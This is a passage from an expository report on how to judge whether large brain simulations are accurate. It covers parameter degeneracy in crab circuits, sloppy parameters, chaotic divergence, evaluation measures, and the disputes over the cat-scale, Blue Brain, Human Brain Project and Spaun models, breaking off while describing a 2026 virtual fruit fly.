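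Pronold, van Meegen and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex*, had a similar difficulty with a model of one human hemisphere. They represented each of 34 cortical areas by a patch of one square millimetre, which gave 3.47 million integrate-and-fire neurons and 42.8 billion synapses in total. They then checked the model's wiring for regularities that are known from other animals but had not been built in. For example, the number of connections between areas fell off exponentially with distance, as expected.

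The activity was less realistic. When connections between areas were as strong as those within areas, the areas' activity was hardly correlated, whereas brain scans of resting people show clear patterns of correlation. Pronold and colleagues therefore multiplied the strength of connections between areas by a single factor, using twice that factor for connections onto inhibitory cells. Agreement with recordings from single human neurons barely changed until the factor reached 2.5, then rose abruptly. Near that value, the same network could settle into high or low activity, depending only on the random numbers used in the run.

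This model's behaviour depended heavily on one poorly known multiplier, so the number of neurons and the pattern of wiring were not enough to determine how it behaved. Pronold and colleagues chose the multiplier's value by comparing the model's output with recordings, so the agreement at 2.5 is partly a result of calibration.

### Different circuits with the same rhythm

Errors can also cancel out. The best evidence comes from the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons that drives stomach muscles in crabs and lobsters. Part of it generates the pyloric rhythm, in which a group of pacemaker cells and two other cell types, LP and PY, fire bursts of spikes in a fixed order.

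In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) reduced this circuit to three model neurons and seven synapses. They gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, from zero to strong enough to dominate the receiving cell. They also used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, all of which behaved like the real cells in isolation. They simulated all 20,250,000 possible circuits.

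About 20 per cent of the circuits fired in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then applied a stricter test, using 15 features of the rhythm recorded from 99 lobsters, including its period and the length of each burst. A total of 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 per cent, fell within the lobsters' range on all 15.

The successful circuits had little in common. Every combination of the model neurons appeared among them, and six of the seven synapses took every strength tested, including zero. The seventh, from LP to PY, was almost always weak, as it is in the real animal. Prinz and colleagues then selected groups of circuits whose rhythms matched a chosen example to within 10 per cent on every feature. Even within these groups, most synapse strengths varied over the whole range.

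A good rhythm is therefore poor evidence that a model has the right synapses. Realistic neurons don't guarantee a good rhythm either, since almost 98 per cent of the circuits failed the stricter test. We can't infer from that figure how often a carefully measured circuit would fail, because Prinz and colleagues deliberately included extreme synapse strengths.

They also found circuits with identical synapses that behaved quite differently because their neurons had different ion channels; in one, the pacemaker was silent. Even a perfect connectome that included every synaptic strength could not have distinguished these circuits. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) tested 100 model circuits with different parameters and found that the rhythm withstood changes to synapses better than changes to the neurons' ion channels. This is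 a problem for anyone building a model from electron microscope images, which show synapses well but channels poorly. Nobody knows whether the same holds for larger circuits.

### When averaging fails

Cells of the same type differ from animal to animal. In *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002) measured three potassium conductances (how easily current flows through a set of open channels) in the same identifiable neuron in 22 crabs, and found that each varied three- to fourfold. Modellers commonly average such measurements to build a single model cell.

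Golowasch and colleagues tested whether it is safe to build a model neuron from conductances averaged across animals. They made 2,000 model neurons with randomly chosen values for five conductances, and 164 of these fired a single spike in each burst. They treated the 164 as if they were the same cell recorded in 164 animals, averaged their conductances and ran the resulting model. It fired three spikes per burst instead of one.

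A second spike needs both a large sodium conductance, to start it, and a large potassium conductance, to reset the cell after the first. One-spike cells lack at least one of the two. For example, one had a sodium conductance of 400 and a potassium conductance of 20 (in millisiemens per square centimetre), while another had 50 and 100. A cell halfway between them has 225 and 60, which is a fair amount of both. On a graph of the two conductances, the one-spike cells form an L shape, and their average falls in the space between its arms.

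Averaging often works, and it worked here for cells that fired two or more spikes per burst. But researchers who measured sodium conductance in one set of cells and potassium conductance in another could not tell whether averaging would work for theirs. Golowasch and colleagues recommend measuring several conductances in the same cell. Mineault and colleagues, however, consider it "impractical to impossible" to measure the physiology of every cell and synapse in one brain, and expect modellers to estimate the values from cell types studied elsewhere. Many of the values in a model built from a scan of the official's brain would therefore come from other people's cells.

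Averaging recordings of activity can fail too. According to eLife's *Why a brain is more than the sum of its parts*, researchers averaged the activity of each neuron across many roundworms and could not use the result to predict what other worms would do. Brennan and Proekt instead modelled how the state of the whole nervous system changed over time. Their model, built from one set of worms, predicted the behaviour of another.

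### Parameters that the data barely constrain

If many sets of parameters fit the data, modellers might do better to measure the parameters directly. Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007), in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, argue that this can be surprisingly ineffective. They examined 17 published models of processes inside cells and organisms, such as daily rhythms and metabolism, and calculated how much each model's output changed when its parameters moved away from their published values. For small changes, the average squared change in output is roughly

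χ² ≈ ½ Σ hₖ aₖ²

Here aₖ is the distance moved along the k-th combination of parameters, measured as a relative change, and hₖ is how sensitive the output is to that combination. Gutenkunst and colleagues call combinations with a large h "stiff" and those with a small h "sloppy". In all but one of the models, the largest h was more than a million times the smallest. Because the distance is squared, a modeller could move the parameters over a thousand times as far along the sloppiest combination as along the stiffest for the same change in output.

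One of the models describes how cells respond to growth factors. Its developers fitted its 48 parameters to 68 data points, which left every parameter uncertain by more than a factor of 50. The model still gave narrow predictions of what would happen after an intervention, because the data had constrained the few combinations of parameters that those predictions depended on. Experiments confirmed some of the predictions.

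Gutenkunst and colleagues then calculated how precisely someone would have to measure each parameter individually to predict equally well. For a prediction about cells with one signalling pathway blocked, 24 parameters mattered, and each would need to be known to within about 25 per cent. For about 18 of the 24, knowing that one parameter only to within a thousandfold range could make the prediction useless, even if the other 23 were known to within 25 per cent.

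This is a serious argument against relying on measured parts alone. A neuroscientist who has measured all but one of the important quantities very well may make worse predictions than a colleague who fits the whole model to the system's overall behaviour. But the calculation assumes that the model has the right equations, and none of the 17 models was of a brain. Gutenkunst and colleagues acknowledge that a model can fit the data even when it is wrong in important ways, for example when one simulated pathway reproduces the combined effect of two real ones.

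A fit also constrains only the combinations that affected the data. A new condition may depend on a different combination.

### Circuits that agree until conditions change

Suppose that two currents, a and b, both help to excite a neuron, and that the cell's behaviour depends only on their total. Recordings at 10°C show that the total is 12. One model has a = 10 and b = 2, another has a = 2 and b = 10, and both fit perfectly. Now the water warms by 10°C. Channels differ in how strongly they respond to heat, and physiologists describe this with a number called Q₁₀, the factor by which a quantity grows over ten degrees. If Q₁₀ is 2 for a and 1.5 for b, the totals become:

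- 2 × 10 + 1.5 × 2 = 23 in the first model
- 2 × 2 + 1.5 × 10 = 19 in the second

No amount of extra data at 10°C would have revealed this difference.

Real crabs diverge in a similar way. *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator* (Rinberg, Taylor and Marder, 2013) describes experiments on pacemaker cells isolated from 14 crabs. The species' surroundings range from about 8 to 24°C during a day. From 11 to 19°C the rhythm sped up, and the differences between animals did not grow. Above 23°C, the pacemakers behaved in various ways. By 31°C, seven had stopped, some gradually and others abruptly, three had kept speeding up, and four had levelled off or slowed. In the paper's simple models of the pacemaker, versions that were nearly identical at 11°C also diverged widely in the heat.

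The likely cause is the hidden variety that Prinz and colleagues found in their simulations. Drugs can expose this variety, just as heat can. *Ih block reveals separation of timescales in pyloric rhythm response to temperature changes in Cancer borealis* (2024) reports that blocking a single current affected crabs in substantially different ways, probably because some rely on that current more than others. A model fitted to one crab may therefore fail to predict how the same drug affects another.

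However, changing the conditions does not always distinguish rival models. In *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit*, Alonso and Marder (2020) searched for temperature sensitivities that would preserve the rhythm of 36 models of the pyloric circuit from 10 to 25°C, and found them for all 36. The rhythm sped up as the temperature rose, but the cells kept their order and relative timing.

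Warming had very different effects inside the models. The pacemaker's sodium current more than doubled in one and fell slightly in another. A current that ended each burst at 10°C might no longer do so at 25°C, so deleting it could have different consequences at the two temperatures. All the models would have passed a test that stopped at 25°C, but at higher temperatures their rhythms broke down in different ways.

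New conditions are therefore most informative when they strain the mechanism. We may learn very little from offering the official the same bribe in ten different offices. We may learn more by offering it after she has gone a night without sleep, because sleep loss could change the balance between the processes that led her to refuse.

### How far ahead can a simulation predict?

Even a simulation with perfect parts would soon lose track of an individual brain if the brain is chaotic. A small difference δ between two copies then grows exponentially at first, to δ·e^(λt) after time t, where λ is the growth rate. If the largest tolerable error is Δ, predictions remain useful until roughly

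t ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

This time is the prediction horizon. If Δ is 1, the logarithm is about 6.9 for an initial error of 10⁻³ and about 13.8 for an initial error of 10⁻⁶, so knowing the starting state a thousand times more precisely only doubles the horizon. If 1/λ were 20 milliseconds, the horizon would grow from about 138 to 276 milliseconds, and a further thousandfold improvement would add another 138 milliseconds.

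Experiments suggest that small disturbances spread in the cortex. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) recorded from the part of the rat cortex that handles touch from the whiskers, and found that one extra spike in a neuron produced about 28 additional spikes in the cells it connects to. They calculated from this that the network must generate a lot of pure noise, and concluded that the cortex probably relies mainly on how often cells fire rather than exactly when.

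Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, tested this more directly in a simulation, where they controlled everything. They used a model of 31,346 rat neurons from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate brain tissue in detail. They saved the model's complete state, then restarted it twice with different random noise. Within 20 milliseconds, the cells' voltages differed between the two runs by more than half as much as between unrelated runs. When they removed the noise and added one spike to one run, the two runs took longer to diverge but still became completely different. In the human model of Pronold and colleagues, the effects of one extra spike reached all 34 areas in under 50 milliseconds.

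Even weak outside input can briefly overcome this divergence. When Nolte and colleagues sent their model weak signals like those from the senses, its cells fired at times that were reliable to within milliseconds. Recordings from real animals also show reliable firing. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) found in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex* that when mice touched objects with their whiskers, the cells' responses varied less than random firing would, and often as little as is theoretically possible. In *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex* (2026), researchers triggered spikes in one neuron of an awake mouse and could identify that neuron from the response of the surrounding network.

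So how far ahead a model can predict a brain's activity depends on the circumstances. Comparing a model with an animal moment by moment makes sense just after a clear stimulus, but much less sense when the animal is sitting quietly. A mismatch in spontaneous activity after half a second may mean only that the model and the animal started from slightly different states.

### Comparing long-run behaviour

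A small error in the starting state usually doesn't change long-run averages, but an error in a loop's gain does. Comparing long-run averages can therefore reveal faulty parts even when chaos makes moment-by-moment comparison useless. The main exception is a system with more than one stable state, such as Pronold and colleagues' model near its critical setting, where chance differences in the starting state may determine which average the system settles into.

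Mineault and colleagues therefore recommend different measures for different timescales. Over short periods, researchers can use the average error in predicted limb positions or neural activity. Over long periods, they can compare the whole distribution of states that the model and the animal pass through, the geometry of their activity patterns, or the rules by which one state leads to the next. The last comparison is needed because a model could pass through the same states as the animal in the wrong order.

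They also discuss the embodied Turing test, in which a judge watches a virtual animal in a range of environments. The judge assesses whether a virtual beaver behaves as beavers do, not whether it does exactly what a particular beaver did. Mineault and colleagues suggest that software could take over some of the judging, but warn that developers might then optimise their models to pass the software's checks.

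These measures can disagree. Pronold and colleagues used two scores to compare the correlations between brain areas in their model with those in brain scans. When they raised the multiplier to 2.5, the score based on the relative pattern of correlations fell from 0.47 to 0.33, while the score that also counted their absolute size rose to 0.46. Scans from two different people matched each other at about 0.6 on either score. The setting they call the best fit therefore did worse than a weaker setting on one reasonable measure.

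Rare events are a bigger problem. One distribution measure that Mineault and colleagues list is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probability P of each outcome in the target with its probability Q in the model:

D = Σ P ln(P/Q)

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the official would take one bribe in 10,000 and the model takes one in 100, the divergence is about 0.009. If she opens half her letters with "Dear" and the model opens 60 per cent that way, it is about 0.020. This measure therefore gives a trivial difference in style about twice the weight of a hundredfold increase in corruption.

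The event may also never turn up in the data. If the model does something dangerous in one situation out of 1,000, and researchers compare it with the target in 500 situations, they have about a 61 per cent chance of missing the dangerous behaviour. Mineault and colleagues point to self-driving cars, whose training data may contain too few of the rare situations in which a mistake is critical.

Matching long-run statistics also doesn't show how the model would respond to conditions outside the comparison period. The crabs' pacemakers had similar averages at 11°C, but half of them later failed when heated.

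### The case for building from parts

Measuring the parts can still provide information that data on the whole system lack. In the example of the two currents, any a between 0 and 12 fits the recordings at 10°C, as long as a + b = 12. After warming, the total is 2a + 1.5(12 − a), or 18 + 0.5a, which could be anything from 18 to 24. If an experimenter measures a as 10, to within 10 per cent, the prediction narrows to between 22.5 and 23.5. The measurement doesn't improve the fit at 10°C, which was already perfect, but it removes most of the uncertainty about the total after warming.

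Mineault and colleagues argue that a huge number of models could approximate an animal's activity and behaviour, and that measurements of circuits and channels narrow these to the ones that resemble the brain's own mechanism. They cite results in which added constraints, such as consistency with a connectome, made models generalise more robustly. They also note that there is no precise mathematical theory of when a simulation will remain stable.

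This is compatible with the findings of Gutenkunst and colleagues, who compared measurement alone with fitting alone. In the two-current example, the narrow prediction requires both the measurement of a and the recorded total. Without the total, b could be anything, and a precise value for a would be nearly useless. The prediction also depends on using the right Q₁₀ for each current and on there being no third current. Gutenkunst and colleagues also say that taking a system apart and measuring every parameter individually would remove the sloppiness, although few biological systems allow this.

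Not every detail needs measuring. Mineault and colleagues describe a model of the mouse's visual cortex with 230,000 neurons, about 50,000 of them simulated in biophysical detail. A version made entirely of point neurons, which leave out the cells' shapes, gave consistent results for the outputs that the model's builders compared.

A modeller therefore has to identify and measure the parts that affect the quantity of interest under the new condition. In a circuit of three cells, researchers can identify them by trying millions of combinations. Nobody knows which of the official's synapses or channels would determine her answer to an untraceable bribe, so a long list of accurate measurements might still omit a part that affects it.

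## What did the disputes over large brain simulations show?

Teams that simulate millions or billions of neurons have to choose which details to include before they know which ones matter. Since 2009 these choices have led to several public disputes among neuroscientists and computer scientists. The disputes were partly about money and credit, but they also raised the question of what a large simulation has to match to count as a model of a brain.

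### A simulation the size of a cat's cortex

In November 2009, Rajagopal Ananthanarayanan, Dharmendra Modha and two colleagues from IBM and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory presented a simulation with about as many neurons and synapses as a cat's cortex. It won them a Gordon Bell Prize, an award for high-performance computing. According to Modha (2009), the largest version had 1.62 billion neurons and 8.61 trillion synapses and ran on 147,456 processors. The simulation represented each neuron as a single point without branches. Much of the wiring followed statistics from a study of the cat's cortex, and the synapses changed strength with activity.

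When the team stimulated the network, activity spread through it in a pattern that Modha called "remarkably similar" to those seen in experiments on real brains. The network also alternated between active and quiet periods, as the cortex does in sleep. Modha did not claim any cat-like behaviour and wrote that "the cat (-scale simulation) does not chase the rat". *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner* (Vu, 2009), the Berkeley laboratory's announcement, described the simulation as "near real-time", but Modha put it at 100 to 1,000 times slower than real time.

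Henry Markram, a neuroscientist who was simulating rat cortex at the Swiss university EPFL, wrote an angry letter to IBM's chief technology officer and sent copies to reporters. eWeek's *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam* quotes him calling the presentation a "hoax" and a "PR stunt". In the full letter, which the GitHub user jbenet (2012) reposted, Markram makes three technical objections. He says that the neurons had no branches or detailed ion channels. He also says that researchers had run networks of this kind for decades, and that several existing programs could do the same on a big enough computer. Finally, he says that the result was not even close to an ant's brain in complexity.

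IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) pointed out that the two projects had different aims. IBM was working on brain-inspired chips for DARPA, the US military's research agency, and Modha had repeatedly told journalists that the simulation was cat-scale and not a cat brain. Ben Chandler, a doctoral student on a competing team in the same DARPA programme, doubted that other neural simulators could handle so many processors. His opinion counts against Markram's claim that the work contained no advance in computing.

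Markram's criticism of the biology was stronger. "Cat-scale" refers to the number of components in the simulation, and a network of that size need not resemble a cat's brain in any other way. The spreading waves are also weak evidence of a resemblance, because many kinds of network produce them. Running the same network with its connections scrambled would have been a useful negative control. If the waves had looked just as realistic in that network, they would not have been evidence about the wiring.

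The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung thought Markram's attack also raised doubts about Markram's own project. He wrote in *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, a book excerpt in Scientific American, that anyone can simulate a huge number of equations and claim that the result is like a brain. Markram's neurons were more realistic than Modha's, but neither man had a well-defined criterion for success. Seung accepted that a kind of Turing test might work one day, but it couldn't guide anyone whose model was still nowhere near passing.

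### Blue Brain's piece of rat cortex

Markram's Blue Brain Project started in 2005 in partnership with IBM and published its main result a decade later. *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) described a simulation of about 0.29 cubic millimetres of rat cortex, from the region that handles touch on the hind limb. It contained about 31,000 neurons joined by about 37 million synapses.

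The inputs came mainly from brain slices of two-week-old rats. The team stained more than 14,000 neurons, sorted the 2,052 clearest into types by their shape, and traced 1,009 of them digitally. They identified 55 shapes and 11 firing patterns. An optimisation program adjusted the density of each model neuron's ion channels until the model's responses to injected current resembled recordings from real neurons. The team then tested the models on stimuli that the program had not used, and kept about 40 per cent of the models.

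Nobody had a connectome of this tissue, so the team inferred the wiring. They packed the traced cells into a virtual block and found about 638 million places where an axon passed close to a dendrite. They then deleted about 94 per cent of these, using rules about how many synapses usually join a connected pair of cells and how densely synapses sit along an axon. Seung had objected to an earlier version of this approach, which assumed that synapses form at random wherever fibres touch. Anatomists had already found exceptions to that rule, and he expected them to find many more.

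Markram and colleagues compared the finished block with data that they had not used to build it:

- They simulated staining the tissue for seven chemical markers of inhibitory cells. The numbers of stained cells at each depth correlated with real stains at r = 0.65.
- They predicted 184 million synapses in the block, counting those from fibres that enter it from outside. A separate electron microscopy study gave 182 million.
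- They predicted the size of the voltage change that one cell causes in another, for ten types of connection. The correlation with measurements was 0.6.

These comparisons do test local accuracy, but some are weaker tests than they look. The predicted total number of synapses depended heavily on the length of the dendrites and a published figure for synapses per micrometre, so it could be right even if the wrong cells were connected. A correlation of 0.6 leaves almost two-thirds of the variation in the measured values unexplained.

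The synapses had also needed a large correction. With published synaptic strengths, the simulated voltage changes were consistently too small. Markram and colleagues concluded that the published values were too low because electrodes in the cell body measure distant synapses poorly. They raised the values about threefold for excitatory connections and twofold for inhibitory ones. Other studies had suggested errors of similar size. The team chose the corrections by matching measurements for nine types of connection, then extended them to all 1,941 types in the model, most of which nobody had measured. Excitatory feedback loops could greatly amplify any errors in this extrapolation.

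### What the simulated circuit did

The most convincing network result concerned calcium. Synapses release their transmitter more readily when the fluid around them contains more calcium, and brain slices are usually kept at about twice the concentration found in a living animal. A simulated slice of about 140,000 neurons fired in synchronised bursts roughly once a second at the higher level, but irregularly at the lower one. Markram and colleagues then recorded from real slices at both levels and saw the same change.

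This was a perturbation test with a prediction made before the experiment, but it tested only whether the bursts would stop. Much simpler networks can also lose synchrony when their excitatory synapses weaken, so the result doesn't show that the 55 cell shapes were necessary.

The team also tried to replicate recent findings from living animals without changing the model's original parameters, an approach they called "zero tweak". In one test they sent a pulse through 60 simulated fibres to imitate the flick of a whisker. As in real rats, most cells that responded did so within 10 to 20 milliseconds, and inhibitory cells generally fired first. However, fewer cells reduced their firing than in the animals. In another test they found both "choristers", neurons that fire along with the rest of the population, and "soloists", which don't, but the model had somewhat too many choristers.

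The paper's summary states that the simulations reproduced experiments "without parameter tuning". This is fair in that the team did not adjust synapses to obtain the results. But they chose to run the replications close to the calcium level at which the network switches between synchronised and irregular firing, and at least one result depended on this choice. Recordings from rats had shown groups of three neurons firing in precisely timed sequences. The model produced these sequences at a calcium concentration of 1.25 millimolar but not at 1.0. Markram and colleagues give 0.9 to 1.1 as the usual range in a living animal, rising to 1.2 or 1.3 as it falls asleep. The model therefore reproduced the finding at a calcium level more typical of a rat falling asleep than of an alert one.

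They also chose studies that were technically feasible to imitate, and judged several of the matches by eye. They did not set a threshold in advance for how many soloists would count as a failure.

The results could not show whether a rat with this cortex would walk normally, and the team did not claim that they could. The simulated block had no limb to move and no other brain areas to send signals to. Only about 20 per cent of the synapses in the block came from cells inside it, and the team replaced most of the missing input with a steady current that brought the neurons closer to firing. Synapses could strengthen or weaken briefly, but the model left out long-term learning, glial cells and neuromodulators such as dopamine.

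### A larger model and the end of Blue Brain

EPFL closed the Blue Brain Project at the end of 2024, and the non-profit Open Brain Institute took over its tools. One of the project's largest models appeared in its final form more than a year later, in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II, Physiology and experimentation)* (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues, 2026). The model simulates most of the rat's touch cortex, with 4.2 million neurons and 13.2 billion synapses.

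They were more explicit about calibration. Once they had fitted a parameter at one level, such as the strength of a synapse, they did not change it to improve the network's behaviour. That left ten free parameters, all describing input from parts of the brain that were not in the model. They then recreated five published experiments with the same settings. They state that they had used two of these for calibration, so the other three are better evidence. They also report where the model's activity differs from that of real animals.

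Isbister and colleagues' most useful result for judging such models came from changing the wiring. Electron microscopy of mouse cortex had shown that different types of inhibitory cell tend to connect to different targets, which the original wiring rules had left out. The team built a second version that included these patterns. Its inhibitory cells received more inhibition than before and needed more outside input to fire at the rates seen in animals. Once the team adjusted that input, both versions could match the recorded rates, even though at least one of them had the wrong wiring. This is the same problem as in the lobster circuits, but in a model of millions of neurons. When the team stimulated the two versions, however, excitatory cells in the second responded more strongly near the surface of the cortex and more weakly in the deeper layers than those in the first.

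Other researchers can use the model for narrower questions. *Computational modeling reveals biological mechanisms underlying the whisker flick EEG* used a portion with about 210,000 neurons to study which cells generate the electrical signal that a whisker flick produces at the scalp. It ran the simulation with both versions of the wiring, so any conclusion that holds in both doesn't depend on which version is more accurate.

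### The revolt against the Human Brain Project

Markram told an audience in 2009 that a decade would be enough to simulate the human brain on a computer. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which he helped found and lead, began in 2013. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) puts its planned budget at roughly €1 billion over a decade.

In July 2014, more than 150 neuroscientists sent the European Commission an open letter about the Human Brain Project, and several hundred others later added their names. The immediate cause was a plan to remove much of the research on cognition from the project's core. The letter's scientific complaint was that the project's approach was too narrow and likely to miss its goals. A project that dropped the study of thought and behaviour would also lose the data needed to tell whether a simulated brain was thinking or behaving correctly.

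The other complaints were about governance and money. The signatories wanted an independent review of how the project made decisions and more openness about those decisions. National funding agencies were to provide part of the budget, which could have left less for ordinary research grants. Many signatories said they would boycott the project's calls for partners if the Commission did not act.

The project appointed a mediator, Wolfgang Marquardt, who headed the Jülich research centre in Germany. His committee largely supported the critics in its March 2015 report. It recommended returning research on cognition and brain systems to the core, concentrating on tools that many scientists could use, and separating the people who distributed the money from those who received it. It also criticised the project for raising unrealistic expectations. The three-man executive board, which included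 Markram, had already agreed to dissolve. The project ended in 2023 and left behind the EBRAINS infrastructure.

Mediation could change who controlled the budget, but scientists still disagreed about what a bottom-up simulation could show. A researcher quoted in Nautilus' *The Big Problem with Big Science Ventures* argued that modellers would always have to estimate or make up many details, so the finished model would be "as complex as the biological system, but wrong". A model with errors can still be accurate enough for a stated purpose, so this objection is too strong, but it is much harder to answer when nobody has stated a purpose.

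Markram answered that he had meant the simulation as a test bed, where scientists could try out ideas without experimenting on an animal (Yong 2019, *The Human Brain Project Hasn’t Lived Up to Its Promise*). The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay replied that this was circular, because scientists would already need a very advanced understanding of the brain to build the test bed. Scientific American's *Challenges in Simulating a Human Brain* argued that if complex behaviour results from many interacting components, removing one at a time may explain little, and nobody could test every combination.

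The circularity is only partial. In Blue Brain's calcium experiment, the simulation suggested a result that the team then checked in real tissue, which is how a test bed should work. But a drug company could not rely on that result to predict how a new antidepressant would act, because that question lies far outside the validation domain.

In *The Scientific Case for Brain Simulations* (Einevoll, Destexhe and colleagues, 2019), scientists from the Human Brain Project argued that neuroscientists can study both neurons and behaviour, but will probably need large simulations to show how one produces the other. They compared this to weather forecasting, which uses the physics of small patches of air to predict the weather across the globe. Adrienne Fairhall, a neuroscientist with a background in physics, told Yong that the analogy doesn't work. One important difference is that forecasters find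 out the next day whether they were right, and have corrected their models in this way for decades. Simulating a block of cortex without a body yields no predictions about behaviour that anyone could check.

Stiefel and Brooks (2019), in *Why is There No Successful Whole Brain Simulation (Yet)?*, criticised whole-brain efforts for usually lacking a clear hypothesis and for having too little data to constrain their parameters. These faults make each other worse, because a team needs a clear hypothesis to work out which parameters it must know well and therefore which to measure first.

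### Spaun and the case for simpler neurons

Chris Eliasmith's group at the University of Waterloo in Canada had started from behaviour. In *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain* (2012), Eliasmith, Stewart and colleagues presented Spaun, a model with 2.5 million integrate-and-fire neurons arranged into simplified versions of about 20 brain areas. Spaun received images of digits and symbols through a simulated eye and wrote its answers with a simulated arm. It could perform eight tasks, including copying a digit, remembering a list, counting, learning which of several options gave the most reward, and completing a pattern of the kind found in intelligence tests.

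Some of Spaun's mistakes resembled human ones. For example, it recalled the digits at the beginning and end of a list better than those in the middle. It recognised about 94 per cent of handwritten digits it had not seen before, compared with about 98 per cent for people. Blue Brain's circuit had far more biological detail but could neither recall lists nor recognise digits.

However, Spaun's builders decided what each part should compute, then calculated connection strengths that would make the neurons compute it. Its success therefore shows that spiking neurons could perform these tasks in this way. The human-like pattern of errors is only modest evidence that the human brain performs them the same way. Spaun also couldn't learn an entirely new task. A model of this kind would respond to a bribe however its builders had designed it to respond.

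In *The Use and Abuse of Large-Scale Brain Models* (2014), Eliasmith and Trujillo argued that large models should be closely tied to behaviour and that modellers should be able to vary the amount of detail. They worried about projects in which researchers insist on one correct level of detail and expect interesting behaviour to emerge from it. On this view, a detail belongs in a model if the question being studied depends on it. For example, a model used to study a drug that blocks ion channels needs to include those channels, but a model of how people remember lists may not.

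In *BioSpaun* (2016), Eliasmith, Gosmann and Choo replaced some of Spaun's simple neurons with detailed ones that had branches and ion channels, and the model still performed its tasks about as well. They then simulated tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks sodium channels, and observed how the model's performance changed. They needed the detailed neurons to simulate the poison's action on sodium channels, even though those neurons had not improved performance on the ordinary tasks.

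This rule works well when modellers know what a question depends on. It helps less with safety-relevant behaviour in unfamiliar conditions, because a detail that makes no difference in any familiar test might matter in a new one. A model of the official that omits sodium channels might answer every interview question correctly and be useless for predicting how she would act under a new medication. Her ministry would have to think of asking about medication before it could discover the omission.

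### Mouse and human scale in the 2020s

In November 2025, the Allen Institute and Japanese researchers led by Tadashi Yamazaki announced a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer. It had about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and took roughly 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. The neurons had branches and ion channels, so Markram's complaint about IBM's point neurons doesn't apply. The model had no synaptic learning and no body. The team mainly showed that a computer can run a detailed model of this size at a practical speed. In May 2026, the Allen Institute still used a much smaller model, a 230,000-neuron column of visual cortex, as its example of progress in simulating the mouse brain.

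Human-scale models use much simpler neurons. Schons describes a test of a basic human-scale model on about 14,000 graphics processors. The model ran 120 times slower than real time because the connections between processors could not carry data fast enough. Modha had predicted in 2009 that a human-scale simulation might run in near real time by 2019.

*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of this kind built by a group at Fudan University in Shanghai. It had 86 billion neurons, roughly fifty times as many as IBM's cat-scale network. The group adjusted the model's parameters until its activity resembled a person's brain scans, so its agreement with those scans is a result of calibration. Scans also average the activity of very large numbers of neurons, so a great many different settings could produce the same scans. Zanichelli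 and colleagues describe human-scale runs as feasibility tests.

### Rating the models

For their 2025 report, Zanichelli and colleagues rated existing brain models from 0 to 3 on about ten dimensions, covering both what a model contains and what it does. Five of them show how the scale works:

| Dimension | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Artificial or random | Simple statistical rules | Complex statistical rules or a partial connectome | Complete, verified connectome |
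| Neurons | None specified | Units that do not spike | Point neurons that spike | Neurons with several compartments |
| Plasticity | None | Short-term changes | Lasting changes that depend on spike timing | Connections also grow and disappear |
| Behaviour | None | Some familiar conditions | All familiar conditions | New conditions |
| Learning | None | Seconds | Days | Years |

No model scored highly on every dimension, and some of the features on the scale did not appear in any model at all.

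A scale like this helps show what the disputes were about, because Modha's IBM model and Markram's Blue Brain model would each lead on a different dimension. By the scale's wording, IBM's point neurons would score 2 and Blue Brain's branched neurons would score 3. IBM's model would score higher for plasticity, because its synapses learned from the timing of spikes, while those in Blue Brain's 2015 model changed only briefly. Spaun would score higher than both on behaviour, although its neurons were no more detailed than IBM's.

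But most of the dimensions, like the baseline for a minimal brain emulation, grade what a model includes rather than how accurate it is. The behaviour column comes closest to what the ministry needs, because its top grade requires the right behaviour in new conditions. Even there, the scale doesn't specify which conditions to test or how closely the model must match the animal.

Sixteen years after the dispute over the cat simulation, Zanichelli and colleagues list the lack of standardised evaluation criteria first among three challenges that affect the whole field. Some standard tests now exist. Schons describes one for larval zebrafish, ZAPBench, in which models forecast the activity of more than 70,000 recorded neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues want evaluations to also check how a model behaves in a body and how it responds to controlled perturbations.

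## Does lifelike behaviour show that a brain model is right?

Blue Brain's simulated block of cortex had no body, so it had no behaviour to observe. By 2026, several groups had connected simulated nervous systems to simulated bodies, and some of the results looked very much like animals. But a virtual fly that walks like a fly may not have a brain like a fly's.

### The virtual fly of March 2026

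In early March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up that hopes to emulate human brains, released a video of a virtual fruit fly. The fly walked towards slices of banana, stopped to clean itself when imaginary dust built up, then walked on and ate. Dots flickered beside it in the shape of a fly's brain. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Eon's chief executive, Andregg (2026), called the fly "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy".

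Two days later, Eon Systems published a more modest technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). Eon had combined parts that other researchers had already published. The brain was the 2024 whole-brain fly model from Berkeley, which uses integrate-and-fire neurons. A second model represented part of the visual system. The body, NeuroMechFly, had 87 joints and moved inside a physics simulator. Eon slightly modified the controllers that came with it, which are programs trained to imitate the movements of real flies.

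The system repeated the same cycle every 15 milliseconds of simulated time:

1. Events in the virtual world activated sensory neurons in the brain model. Dust, for example, activated touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model calculated how the activity spread.
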